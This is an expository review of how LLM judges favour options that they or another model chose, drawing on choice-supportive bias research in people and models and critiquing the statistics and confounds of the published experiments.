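# How language-model evaluators judge options that they or another model chose

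## What it means to evaluate a choice after it has been made

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer or continue the text it receives, called the prompt. People now use these models to assess work as well as to produce it. An LLM judge, or evaluator, is an LLM that someone asks to score, rank or explain options or outputs, such as two answers to a medical question, a piece of code, or the applicants for a job. In many of these uses, a model has already made a recorded choice between the options before the judge begins, and that model may be the judge itself.

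Psychologists have reported since the 1950s that people tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it. It is hard to test whether language models do something similar. A model may have made the choice, the prompt may only say that it did, or the model may have preferences that would have led it to the same choice. Each of these could change a score without the other two.

### Scores and comparisons

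An early study of the practice, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), gave two reasons for using a model as a judge: the method scales to large numbers of items, and the judge can supply an explanation with its verdict. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) writes the arrangement as

R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ)

where J is the judge, C₁ to Cₙ are the items and R is the result. When n = 1 the evaluation is pointwise: the judge sees a single item and usually returns a number. When n = 2 it is pairwise, and the judge usually returns a preference. With more than two items it is listwise.

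A judge can favor different outputs depending on whether it scores them separately or compares them directly. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out that a judge may score one output 5 and another 4, yet fail to prefer the first consistently when it sees the two side by side. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the response that a judge had liked less and rewrote it to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without making it any better. The judges reversed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared responses directly, against about 9% when they scored each response separately. In a further test, where the two responses were equally good by construction, the judges gave identical separate scores in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

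The four judges in that work were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, well behind today's leading systems, so the percentages may not apply to those systems. The pattern is still a warning for anyone who studies past choices, because a judge forced to choose between options can base its verdict on a small, irrelevant difference. That one option was already chosen may be such a difference.

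### Two candidates and a decision

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to choose and another to evaluate. The decision agent reads descriptions of two options, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features, and picks one. The evaluator then receives both descriptions and the decision, and explains what certain features suggest about an option.

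Suppose a company has one vacancy, and the decision agent has picked Candidate A over Candidate B. Both files contain the line "prefers written to spoken communication", and the evaluator has to explain what this trait suggests about each applicant. The trait is neither good nor bad in itself. It could suggest someone who thinks before answering and leaves a clear record, or someone who avoids colleagues. If the evaluator gives A the favorable reading and B the unfavorable one, the trait cannot explain the difference, because both applicants have it. Something else in the files might explain it, which is why Zhuang and colleagues shuffled the features between the options at random.

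Working systems divide the labour in the same way, though sometimes one model does both jobs. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes search systems in which the LLM procedure that ranks the documents also grades the ranking afterwards.

### The roles an evaluator can have

Evaluators differ in the part they played in the decision and in the information they have about it. For the two applicants, the possibilities look like this:

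| Role of the evaluator | What the evaluator has before it |
|---|---|
| It chose in the same conversation | Its own earlier turn, in which it picked A, and then the question about the trait |
| The prompt credits the choice to the evaluator | Both files and the line "Candidate A was chosen by you" |
| The prompt credits the choice to another model | Both files and the line "Candidate A was chosen by another language model" |
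| The prompt reports a choice and no chooser | Both files and the line "Candidate A was chosen" |
| The prompt mentions no choice | Both files and nothing else |

A choice label is a statement that an option was chosen or rejected. An authorship label is a statement about who made the choice or who wrote the text. The line "Candidate A was chosen by you" contains both.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models pick story ingredients from a fixed list and later showed each judge the same selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". One label was necessarily false, which lets an experimenter separate the effect of having made a selection from the effect of being told that one made it.

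*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit attribution, where the prompt names the author, from implicit attribution, where the layout of the conversation suggests one. A chat with a language model consists of user turns and assistant turns, and text in an assistant turn looks like the model's own work. When the model rates text it has just produced, the evaluation is on-policy. When an experimenter has pasted someone else's text into the assistant turn, the layout is the same but the evaluation is off-policy.

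These distinctions matter because a result from one role cannot be assumed to hold for the others. Chae and colleagues found that authorship labels alone changed ratings. Khullar and colleagues, using other tasks, found that stating authorship had very little effect, while the layout of the conversation had a much larger one. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model's tendency to favour an earlier answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to a different LLM.

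The last row of the table describes blind evaluation, in which the prompt doesn't tell the judge who chose or wrote what it scores. The judge may still be the model that picked Candidate A in an earlier conversation. If so, it will still have the preferences that led to that choice.

### Three biases that can occur separately

Choice-supportive bias is judging an option more favourably because it was chosen, and a rejected one less favourably because it was rejected. Some definitions cover only the chosen option. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025), for example, defines the bias as the systematic attribution of positive traits to chosen options. The wider definition is more useful here because an evaluator could underrate B without overrating A. To isolate the bias, suppose that a human recruiter picked A and the prompt reads only "Candidate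 A was chosen". The evaluator praises A's preference for writing and finds fault with B's. It had no part in the decision and is not told that it did, so its judgements cannot be a response to its own work.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs or selections higher than others' by more than their quality warrants. It can occur even when the judge isn't told which ones are its own. Suppose one model picked applicant A, another picked applicant B, and independent assessors find the two equally good. The first model later scores both files without being told who picked which, and it puts A ahead because it still has the leanings that led it to pick A. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that judges favoured their own answers without information about who had written them, and describes this as an affinity for a model's own output rather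 than recognition of it. A preference that quality justifies is not bias, and Khullar and colleagues note that a stronger model may favour its own answers because they really are better.

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same content more favourably when it is presented as the evaluator's own. It can occur even if the evaluator didn't write the content or reject an alternative. Suppose a person writes a short paragraph on what A's preference for writing means for the job, and the evaluator rates how sound the paragraph is. In one version, the paragraph appears in the user's turn. In the other, the experimenter pastes it into the assistant's turn, as though the evaluator had written it. If the second version gets a higher rating, the presentation must have caused the difference, because the words are identical and the evaluator wrote neither copy.

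In ordinary use, the three often occur together. When an evaluator picks A and then rates it in the same conversation, it is rating an option that has been chosen, it leans towards A, and the choice appears in its own turn. We can't tell from a high rating which of these contributed to it. The label "chosen by you" also combines a choice label with an authorship label, so measuring the effect of "by you" requires a comparison with "chosen" alone.

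Position bias, by contrast, is favouring an option because of where it appears, such as choosing Candidate A because A's file comes first. It can also affect pointwise scoring. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that judges prefer score options at particular places in the list of possible scores.

### What people do with their own choices

Research on how people re-evaluate their choices begins with Brehm's (1956) *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*. He asked 225 female students at the University of Minnesota to rate eight articles, such as a toaster and a desk lamp, on a scale from 1 to 8. Each student then chose one of two articles to keep as payment and rated all eight again with the objects out of sight. This procedure is now called the free-choice paradigm. Among students who chose between two articles of nearly equal appeal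 and read no further information about them, the rating of the chosen article rose by 0.26 points and that of the rejected one fell by 0.66, after correcting for the usual drift between repeated ratings. Only the fall was statistically reliable by itself. Brehm also gave 30 students an article without offering a choice. Their corrected ratings of the gift did not change, so ownership alone could not explain the rise.

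Brehm was testing the theory of cognitive dissonance, which his adviser Leon Festinger had developed. According to the theory, every advantage of the rejected option conflicts with the decision to reject it, and people feel pressure to remove this conflict. They do so by raising their opinion of the option they chose and lowering their opinion of the one they rejected.

The experiment has a well-known weakness, which Chen and Risen pointed out and Izuma and Murayama (2013) discuss in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. A choice reveals preferences that a noisy first rating missed, so the ratings of the chosen and rejected options can move apart even if choosing doesn't change preferences.

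After making a choice, people tend to remember the chosen option more favourably, as well as liking it more. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked 142 Princeton students to choose between two job candidates, each with four good and four bad traits. Five minutes later the students saw the sixteen traits again, mixed with four new ones, and had to say whether each had belonged to the first candidate, the second or neither. On average, their answers favoured the candidate they had chosen by 0.22 standard deviations, mostly because of how they assigned the good traits. The same bias appeared for the new traits, which the students had not seen while choosing, so at least part of it must have arisen during the memory test.

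Mather and colleagues explain the effect without appealing to discomfort. People assume that the option they picked was the more attractive one, so when they cannot remember which option had a good trait, they attribute it to the one they picked. The choices in the study were hypothetical, which suggests that the effect does not require strong emotion. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, later found that people remember the option they believe they chose more favourably, even when they are wrong about which one they chose. Their mistaken belief is the human counterpart of a prompt that mislabels which option was chosen.

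The inferential account applies to language models more easily than the dissonance account does, because it requires only a habit of treating chosen things as good, not an unpleasant feeling. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the bias from human-written text, but their experiments do not test this.

### When a favourable judgement is a bias

The assumption that a chosen option was probably the better one is often perfectly sensible. Suppose that the evaluator has only a one-page summary of each applicant, while the decision agent read the full applications and the interview notes. On the summaries alone, the evaluator puts the chance that A is the better candidate at one half. Let q be the probability that the decision agent picks the better of two candidates. After the evaluator reads that A was chosen, Bayes' rule gives

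P(A is better | A was chosen) = ½q / (½q + ½(1 − q)) = q

If the decision agent is right 80% of the time and it chose A, the evaluator should be 80% confident in A, and giving A a higher score is a correct use of the evidence. If a coin toss picked A, the choice carries no information about which option is better, and raising or lowering A's score because of it is an error.

A favourable judgement is therefore biased when the label changes the score of the same content but carries no relevant information. Tripathi and colleagues give a general form of this test for irrelevant features such as an assertive tone. A judgement is biased if adding the feature changes the evaluation of a response without making the response better on the criterion the judge was supposed to apply. Showing that a label is irrelevant is difficult. An evaluator that has the same files as the decision agent should gain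 much less from the label than one that has only summaries. It may still gain a little, because the label reflects a second reading of the same evidence, which can correct a careless first one.

Neutral traits make for a stricter test. A's selection may be evidence that A is the better applicant overall, but it does not justify treating a preference for writing as a strength in A and a weakness in B, unless that trait helped decide the choice. It is harder to tell whether authorship labels are legitimate evidence. "Your own selection" would be real evidence of quality if the judge had evidence that it selects better than other models do, and "another language model" could refer to a stronger or weaker system. An experimenter can show that the label changed the score by testing the same selection under each label. Calling that change an error also assumes that the judge had no good reason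 to favor one source over the other.

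## Recall tests: which option had which feature

Each question in a recall test has a right answer, so researchers don't have to decide when a favourable opinion is justified. Mather and colleagues gave such a test to students who had chosen between two job candidates. A single mistake is weak evidence of choice-supportive bias. The bias appears as a pattern across many mistakes, in which choosers remember the rejected option's good features as belonging to the chosen one, and the chosen option's bad features as belonging to the rejected one.

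### Henkel and Mather's experiments with people

Henkel and Mather asked 80 undergraduates to choose between two roommates, two summer internships, two apartments, two cars and two possible dating partners. Each option had ten to twelve features, and the two options in a pair had equal numbers of good and bad ones. For example, the red car had comfortable seats and a stereo, but a dent and an unidentified rattle. The black car had airbags and a powerful engine, but some rust and no warranty. The descriptions did not mark any feature as good or bad.

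The students circled one option in each pair and took a surprise memory test two days later. They said which option they had picked, then attributed each feature in a shuffled list to option A, to option B or, if they thought it was new, to neither. Each list included six to ten new features.

The students recognised more than 80% of the old features, but they were much worse at remembering which option each came from. When they remembered their choice correctly, they matched 60% of the good features they recognised, and 68% of the bad ones, to the right option, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They matched good features correctly more often when these belonged to the chosen option. They matched bad features correctly slightly more often when these belonged to the rejected option, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

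Henkel and Mather also calculated an asymmetry score, which combines good and bad features in one number. For a pair of options A and B, it starts from

(good features attributed to A + bad features attributed to B) − (good features attributed to B + bad features attributed to A)

where each term is a proportion. They standardised the result so that the average over all students was zero, then reversed its sign for students who had chosen B. The standardising matters because some options were much more popular than others. In one pair, 81% of the students made the same choice. If the good features of that option were also unusually memorable, an uncorrected score would look like a bias towards chosen options even if choosing had no effect on memory.

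Fifty of the 80 students misremembered at least one of their own choices, and in those cases their answers favoured the option they thought they had picked. That belief may have shaped their memory of the features, or a student who vividly remembered the faults of one apartment may have concluded that she must have rejected it.

A second experiment separated these explanations. A week after 61 other students had made their choices, the experimenters gave them test sheets with one option circled in each pair and told them it was the one they had picked. This was false for two of the four pairs in the analysis. Among the 48 students who showed no sign of doubting the reminders, the average asymmetry score was 0.47 after true reminders and 0.50 after false ones. The bias also appeared for new features. Believing at the time of the test that they had chosen an option was therefore enough to produce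 the bias.

People seem to favour an option in memory when they think that somebody had a good reason to select it, even if they did not choose it themselves. Benney and Henkel (2006), in *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, assigned some participants an option instead of letting them choose. These participants favoured the assigned option in memory if they believed that it had been assigned in their interests, based on a personality profile, but not if they believed that the assignment was random. In the recall experiments with language models, the model always makes the choice itself, so these experiments cannot show whether the same is true of models.

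### The same test with language models

Zhuang and colleagues adapted the procedure and the options for 17 models from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model read five pairs of options, with ten features per option, and picked one option from each pair. In the same conversation, the model then received a list of features, some of them new, and had to say where each one belonged. The researchers shuffled the options and features in every round and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero.

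The main measure is how accurately a model matches features to options, calculated separately for good and bad features and for chosen and rejected options. Suppose a model picks the red car, and the list contains five good features from each car. If the model places four of the red car's features correctly but only two of the black car's, its accuracy is 0.8 for the chosen option and 0.4 for the rejected one. An unbiased model should have similar accuracy for both.

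For good features that the models had already seen, accuracy depended strongly on whether the option was chosen or rejected (F = 3454.61). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, so a value this high is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the difference between chosen and rejected options also varied by model, a smaller but still significant interaction (F = 18.78).

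An F value does not measure the size of a bias, because it also rises with the number and consistency of the observations, and a model at temperature zero is likely to answer consistently. In the follow-up study, *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, DeepSeek-R1's gap in accuracy between chosen and rejected options for good features was less than half of GPT-4o's, yet its F value was almost twice as high (287.3 against 151.0).

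The model families differed on bad features. The GPT models tended to attribute these to the chosen option too. Zhuang and colleagues describe this tendency to attribute any feature to the chosen option as a new kind of bias. The other families either resembled the human data, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, or showed a stronger choice-supportive pattern, as Llama 3.1 8B did. Overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no significant choice-supportive bias in this test. Within a family and generation, larger models generally showed less bias than smaller ones.

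Most models also recognised new features as new, so these features revealed little bias. The exceptions were mainly small models. The students in Henkel and Mather's study mistook 43% of the new good features and 28% of the new bad ones for old, even when they remembered their choice correctly. These errors showed that the bias could arise during the memory test. The models made too few such errors to support the same conclusion about them.

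Models might make more errors in a recall test if the new features closely resembled those of the two cars. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often claim to recognise a word that was missing from a list but closely related to the words on it.

### Later figures for four models

The follow-up study, published in November 2025 by a group including four of the original researchers, repeated the recall test before trying to remove the bias through training. The researchers ran 50 trials per model and reported the accuracies separately. The last column below shows the gap for good features minus the gap for bad ones.

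| Model | Good features: chosen / rejected | Gap | Bad features: chosen / rejected | Gap | Difference between gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .661 / .340 | .321 | .565 / .469 | .096 | .225 |
| GPT-4o | .560 / .440 | .120 | .500 / .500 | .000 | .120 |
| Qwen3-235B | .863 / .793 | .070 | .863 / .861 | .002 | .068 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .871 / .814 | .057 | .831 / .872 | −.041 | .098 |

The last column matters because a gap for good features does not prove favouritism. A model that attributed every feature to the option it chose would score 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rejected one, on good and bad features alike, so it would also attribute all the rejected car's faults to the chosen one. Favouritism requires the model to treat good and bad features differently, which Henkel and Mather's analysis tested for. The F value of 3454.61 comes from good features alone, so it can't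 distinguish favouritism from a general tendency to attribute features to the chosen option.

GPT-4o-mini tended to attribute both good and bad features to the option it had chosen, but much more so for good ones. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest gap in accuracy between chosen and rejected options for good features, but it was the only one of the four models that also attributed bad features more accurately when they belonged to the rejected option. Measured by the difference between the gaps for good and bad features, it is more biased than Qwen3-235B.

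The evidence for these two models is uncertain, however. The study lists standard errors of .074 for Qwen3-235B and .083 for DeepSeek-R1, each larger than that model's gap for good features. If the standard errors refer to those gaps, the gaps could easily be due to chance, but that would be hard to reconcile with the very high F values the study reports for the same models.

The GPT models' handling of bad features is also a reason not to assume that models make errors the way people do. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models with people on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In several cases, models and people showed an effect in the same direction but made different errors. In one task, participants say whether a letter matches the one two places earlier. Models and people were both more likely to answer "match" to deceptive near-misses than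 to ordinary non-matching letters. But models answered "match" to 33% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people.

### What an error in this test means

Henkel and Mather's students had to answer from memory after two days or a week, and could fill any gaps with what they believed about their choice. For the models, every feature was still in the conversation, a few turns earlier, so a wrong answer was a failure to retrieve available information rather than forgetting. Zhuang and colleagues therefore classify wrong answers as contextual hallucinations, meaning output that contradicts the text given to the model.

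This changes what a small gap means. Suppose that a model finds the right option with probability r and otherwise guesses, and that its guess falls on the chosen option with probability g. If we ignore the answer "new", its accuracy is

- r + (1 − r)g for features of the chosen option
- r + (1 − r)(1 − g) for features of the rejected option

The gap between them is (1 − r)(2g − 1). It shrinks as retrieval improves, even if the model's guesses remain just as biased. This could explain why larger models did better on the test. They may favour their choices as much as smaller models do but guess less often.

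The two accuracies add up to 1 + r, so the published figures give a rough estimate of r and of the share of guesses that go to the chosen option. For good features, r is about 0.66 for Qwen3-235B and 0.69 for DeepSeek-R1, and about 60% of both models' guesses go to the chosen option. GPT-4o's share is 56%. By this estimate, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 were slightly more biased than GPT-4o when they guessed, even though they had the smallest gaps.

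The same calculation raises a doubt about the GPT figures. For each GPT model, the accuracies for good features add up to almost exactly 1, which would mean that the model retrieved nothing and guessed every time. This is hard to believe because the study reports almost no errors on new features for either model, and a model that can tell which features were in the conversation should have some success in matching them to the right option.

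One possible explanation is that the GPT figures are the shares of features attributed to each option, although the study calls them accuracies. If each option had the same number of features, both perfect recall and random guessing would then give 0.5 for each option. The figures for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 cannot be shares of this kind, because they add up to far more than 1.

Equal scores therefore don't show that a model remembers well. After fine-tuning against the bias, Qwen3-235B's accuracy for good features was .514 for the chosen option and .486 for the rejected one. The gap fell from .070 to .028, but if these are true accuracies, the model also went from matching most features to the correct option to matching about half.

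The wording of the question could also contribute to the gap. In the follow-up study, a sample recall prompt about films repeats the model's selections, then asks the model to label each feature "chosen", "not_chosen" or "none". A model might prefer the label "chosen" because it comes first or sounds more affirmative. It would then attribute both good and bad features to its choice, as the GPT models did. Henkel and Mather's students answered with the name of an option, so a preference for the word "chosen" could not affect their answers. Asking models for the names of the options would remove this possibility for them too.

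Models can lean towards one answer even when they have no choice to defend. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models on word pairs. Sometimes the user supplied both words, and sometimes the model had to produce the second. When asked in the same trial who had supplied a word, the models identified their own words every time. When asked after a whole block of trials, with no feedback on their answers, they were right about 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, where guessing would give 50%, so they attributed too many words to the user. A recall test needs a comparable baseline, such as a condition in which a random draw selects the option, before an experimenter can attribute all of the bias to the choice.

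The original study tested models available in 2024, and the newest models in the follow-up are Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025. Nobody appears to have published the same test on models released in 2026. If newer models retrieve features more reliably, their gaps should be smaller, but by the formula above, smaller gaps alone would not mean the models had stopped favouring their choices. Zhuang and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they also asked models to interpret neutral traits, for which the conversation contains no correct answer to look up.

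## Neutral traits of chosen and rejected options

Zhuang and colleagues used neutral traits to look for choice-supportive bias without relying on a model's recall. However, no interpretation of a neutral trait, such as Candidate A's preference for written communication, is simply right or wrong, so the evidence for bias is a difference between how models describe chosen and rejected options. The choice may not be the only cause of that difference.

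### How the experiment works

Zhuang and colleagues adapted their main scenario, a choice between two job candidates, from research on directors who hire chief executives. In each run, a program draws each candidate's nine features at random and shuffles the order of the features and the candidates. The decision agent gives reasons for its choice, and the evaluator then explains the neutral features. Another model puts the explanations into a standard format, and GPT-4o gives them Tendency Scores from -5 to +5, where a positive score means a favourable interpretation.

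Explaining that A's preference for writing "leaves the team a clear record" would get a score above zero, while explaining that B's preference for writing "may isolate him from colleagues" would get a score below zero. The main measure is the difference between the average scores for chosen and rejected options.

The paper is unclear about who does the evaluating. Its methods section describes a separate evaluator that interprets the neutral features of the chosen candidate, but its results section describes a single agent that picks a candidate and then interprets the neutral features of both. If the model chose and evaluated in one conversation, its context could include its reasons for the decision. Those reasons may already have presented A's preference for writing as a strength, and the model would only have to repeat them. A separate evaluator given only the outcome would have to produce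 the favourable reading on its own. Zhuang and colleagues report that the bias can vary greatly with how much of the context the evaluator keeps, so using a separate evaluator could change the size of the gap.

### Results across models and scenarios

Zhuang and colleagues ran the hiring scenario 50 times on each of 19 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. On average, every model interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavourably, while most interpreted the chosen candidate's favourably or close to neutrally. Llama 3.1 70B showed the least bias, with an average close to zero for chosen candidates. The difference between chosen and rejected candidates was statistically significant (p < .01).

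The experiment did not measure how the same models interpret the same traits when nobody has chosen anything. Without that baseline, it shows the gap between the chosen and rejected candidates, but not how much of the gap is a rise for one and how much is a fall for the other. If the models usually read a "neutral" trait as slightly unfavourable, then an average of zero for the chosen candidate is already a rise. The experiment therefore cannot show whether rejection does more harm than selection does good, which was the pattern in Brehm's experiment with household articles.

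Zhuang and colleagues tested four more scenarios with GPT-4o as the evaluating agent, covering life choices, personal preferences, public policy and healthcare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the options and features, and the researchers checked by hand that each feature could plausibly belong to any option and was clearly good, bad or neutral. The gap was significant in every scenario, but these tests don't show that it holds across topics for all 19 models.

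The follow-up study, *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, repeated the test on four models before trying to remove the bias. It used five candidates in each trial instead of two, with features based on Amazon product reviews and a database of film ratings. The averages over 50 trials were:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.76 | −2.54 | 4.30 |
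| GPT-4o | 2.30 | −3.00 | 5.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.07 | −3.30 | 5.37 |

DeepSeek-R1 has the largest gap here, although it had the smallest gap for good features in the recall test. A model can evidently remember which option had which features and still describe them in a one-sided way. Qwen3-235B did well on both tests. Its explanations were nearly neutral for both chosen and rejected options, so training on human text does not seem to make the bias unavoidable.

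### "Chosen" and "chosen by you"

In another test, Zhuang and colleagues changed the words "was chosen" in the evaluator's prompt to "was chosen by you" and left everything else the same.

| Wording | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was chosen" | 2.30 | −1.6 | 3.9 |
| "was chosen by you" | 3.50 | −2.3 | 5.8 |

The two extra words widened the gap by 1.9 points, or almost half. Zhuang and colleagues interpret this as an effect of perceived control, meaning that the evaluator favours an option more when the prompt presents the evaluator as having chosen it.

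The statistics behind these averages have a problem. The paper gives standard errors of 2.09 and 0.82 for the first row and reports that the gap of 3.9 is significant at p < .001. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(2.09² + 0.82²) ≈ 2.24

The gap would then be only 1.7 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about .08. The values are also too large to be standard errors from 50 runs. Scores between −5 and +5 have a standard deviation of at most about 5, so the standard error of their average is at most about 5/√50, or 0.71.

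The printed values are probably standard deviations, which describe the spread of individual scores, not the uncertainty of their average. The follow-up study supports this reading because it reports the same average for GPT-4o's chosen options, 2.30, with a standard error of 0.28 over 50 trials, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.0. With 50 runs, standard deviations of 2.09 and 0.82 would easily produce p < .001, but they would also produce an F value of about 150. The paper reports an F value of 13.43, which this reading does not explain.

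Each reported test compares chosen with rejected options under a single wording, so neither tests whether the gap grew when the wording changed. If the printed values are standard deviations from 50 runs and the scores are independent, the 1.9-point increase in the gap has a standard error of about 0.35. The increase is therefore probably real, but confirming it would require the individual scores. Zhuang and colleagues also say that "by you" made both scores more consistent, but their figures show this only for chosen options. For rejected options, the spread rose from 0.82 to 0.91.

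### Are people more biased than models?

Zhuang and colleagues gave the hiring scenario to 301 people and kept the responses of 284 after checks on attention and completion time. Nearly all had a university degree or were studying for one, and 55% had a master's degree or a doctorate. Each person chose one of two candidates, then wrote interpretations of three neutral traits for each. GPT-4o scored these interpretations, which averaged 2.11 for chosen candidates and −2.17 for rejected ones, a gap of 4.28.

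Zhuang and colleagues concluded that many of the models were better evaluators than educated people, at least on this bias, because their gaps were smaller. The comparison is unfair if the evaluator was separate from the decision agent, because the people knew that they had made the choice themselves, while the standard prompt told the models only that a candidate "was chosen". The prompt with "was chosen by you" is a closer match, and in the wording test it raised the gap from 3.9 to 5.8, above the human gap of 4.28.

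This doesn't show that people are less biased than all 19 models. A model with a very small gap under the usual wording might still have a smaller gap under "by you" than people did. The "by you" wording also doesn't fully match the people's situation, because they had made a decision, while the evaluator may only have been told that it had. A better comparison would have each model choose and then interpret the traits in the same conversation, with the same materials that the people received. The follow-up study of four models doesn't settle the question either, because they judged different options, but only Qwen3-235B had a gap clearly below 4.28.

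People and models also wrote differently. One participant defended one of his chosen candidate's traits by saying that results matter more than process, and dismissed one of the rejected candidate's traits by saying that great things don't require much attention to small details. Zhuang and colleagues did not observe models appealing to personal values in this way. A blunt statement of personal belief may get a more extreme score than a cautious paragraph with the same leaning. If so, part of the difference in scores between people and models comes from writing style.

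### One model as the scorer

Nearly all these figures depend on how GPT-4o scored explanations written by people and models. In a pilot study, three of the researchers checked more than 100 scored responses and agreed that the scores were valid. This suggests the scores were not arbitrary, but the paper does not report how often the researchers would have given the same score independently.

The more serious worry is that the scorer may have the bias it is supposed to measure. Zhuang and colleagues describe its task as judging how far an explanation implicitly supports the chosen option, which suggests that its input identified that option. Suppose an evaluator chooses candidate A over candidate B, but writes of both that they "prefer to communicate in writing, which suits some teams better than others". A scorer biased towards chosen options might give this sentence +1 for A and −1 for B,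 a gap of 2 points, even though the evaluator described the candidates identically. This is a realistic concern because GPT-4o had one of the largest gaps in the follow-up study.

The follow-up study kept GPT-4o as the scorer so that its results could be compared with the earlier ones across models, but this also carries over any bias in the scorer. Qwen3-235B's near-zero gap puts some limit on that bias, because a scorer that added several points to every chosen option would have given Qwen3-235B a large gap as well. The scorer could still exaggerate the gaps of models whose explanations give it more to interpret.

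Blind scoring would be a better check. A researcher could remove the candidates' names and every reference to the decision from the explanations, shuffle them, and have several models and a few people score them. If the gap remained, it would have to come from what the evaluators wrote. This check would not show why they wrote it, and the choice label is only one possible reason.

### The selection confound

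Suppose the decision agent picks Candidate A partly because it favours people who write things down. An evaluator that also favours them will describe A's preference for writing positively, whether or not it is told that A got the job. It will then interpret the chosen candidate's traits more favourably than the rejected candidate's even if the choice label has no effect. This can also happen when the evaluator and the decision agent are different models, because models with similar training may well have similar preferences.

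The other features can have the same effect. If A has led a successful turnaround and B has missed several deadlines, the decision agent will probably choose A. An evaluator that sees the same files may then interpret "works independently" as confidence in A and as a lack of teamwork in B. The evaluator has no particular preference about the trait itself, but interprets it differently because of the rest of each file.

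Random assignment doesn't remove this problem. The researchers assign features to options at random, but the decision agent determines which option becomes the chosen one. If a model likes red, it will tend to choose whichever option is red and then describe redness favourably. The follow-up study says that new random combinations of features in every trial prevent such preferences from affecting the result, but they only prevent a preference from always helping the first option or the second.

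Psychologists have argued about a similar problem in the free-choice paradigm. Chen and Risen illustrate it with fruit in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010). A person gives an apple, a banana and a cherry the same rating, then chooses the apple over the banana. Since ratings are imprecise, she probably doesn't like all three equally. She could rank them in six orders, and her choice makes the three with the banana above the apple unlikely. The cherry is above the banana in two of the other three, so we should expect her to choose the banana over the cherry only about a third of the time, even if rejecting the banana earlier didn't change her opinion of it.

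An earlier experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom used this procedure with four-year-old children, who took the previously rejected item 37% of the time. The experimenters compared this with 50% and concluded that rejection had made the item less attractive. Chen and Risen point out that stable preferences would produce a figure close to one third.

They also give a mathematical argument for experiments with repeated ratings. Suppose that people initially rate option i higher than option j by Δ points, choose one of them, and rate both again. Call the difference between the second ratings d. If nobody's preferences change and the ratings are unbiased, d averages Δ across everyone. But people who choose i probably like it more, relative to j, than people who choose j do. So d averages more than Δ among people who chose i, and less than Δ among people who chose j. The usual measure of change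 is

- d − Δ for people who chose i
- Δ − d for people who chose j

Both averages are positive. For example, suppose Δ is 1 and three quarters of people choose i, with an average d of 1.5. The rest must have an average d of −0.5 to keep the overall average at 1. The measured change is then (0.75 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 1.5) = 0.75 points, although nobody has changed their mind.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), object that the theorem is incorrect as Chen and Risen state it, though part of it can be recovered. They also note that ratings have moved apart even in experiments where people chose blindly, so the choice could not reveal their preferences. Their reply matters for how psychologists should interpret sixty years of free-choice studies, but it does less to defend the neutral-trait experiment, which has a simpler problem. Brehm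 subtracted an earlier rating from the later one, which removed at least some of each person's existing preference. Zhuang and colleagues have no pre-decision interpretation to subtract, so the gap they measure still includes all of any existing preference.

### Separating the label from the preference

One remedy is to move the choice label. The evaluator interprets the traits once with the label on the option the decision agent picked and again, in a new conversation, with the label on the other option. The rest of the prompt stays the same.

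Let S be the evaluator's prior preference: how much higher it would score the option that the decision agent picked if it saw no label. Let L be the label effect, meaning the number of points that the labels "chosen" and "rejected" together add to the difference between the options. In each case, subtract the score of the option labelled "rejected" from that of the option labelled "chosen":

- with the original label, the gap is L + S
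- with the label moved, the gap is L − S

The preference adds to the label's effect in the original version and subtracts from it in the other, so the mean of the two gaps is L and half their difference is S.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the gap is 3.9 with the original label and 1.1 after the label moves. Then

L = (3.9 + 1.1) / 2 = 2.5

S = (3.9 − 1.1) / 2 = 1.4

The label would account for 2.5 of the original 3.9 points, and the evaluator's own preference for the other 1.4. After the move, the gap would stay at 3.9 if the label explained all of it, and would become −3.9 if preference did, because the evaluator would still favour the same candidate under the label "rejected". Zhuang and colleagues do not report a version with the label moved, so the published gap of 3.9 is compatible with either extreme.

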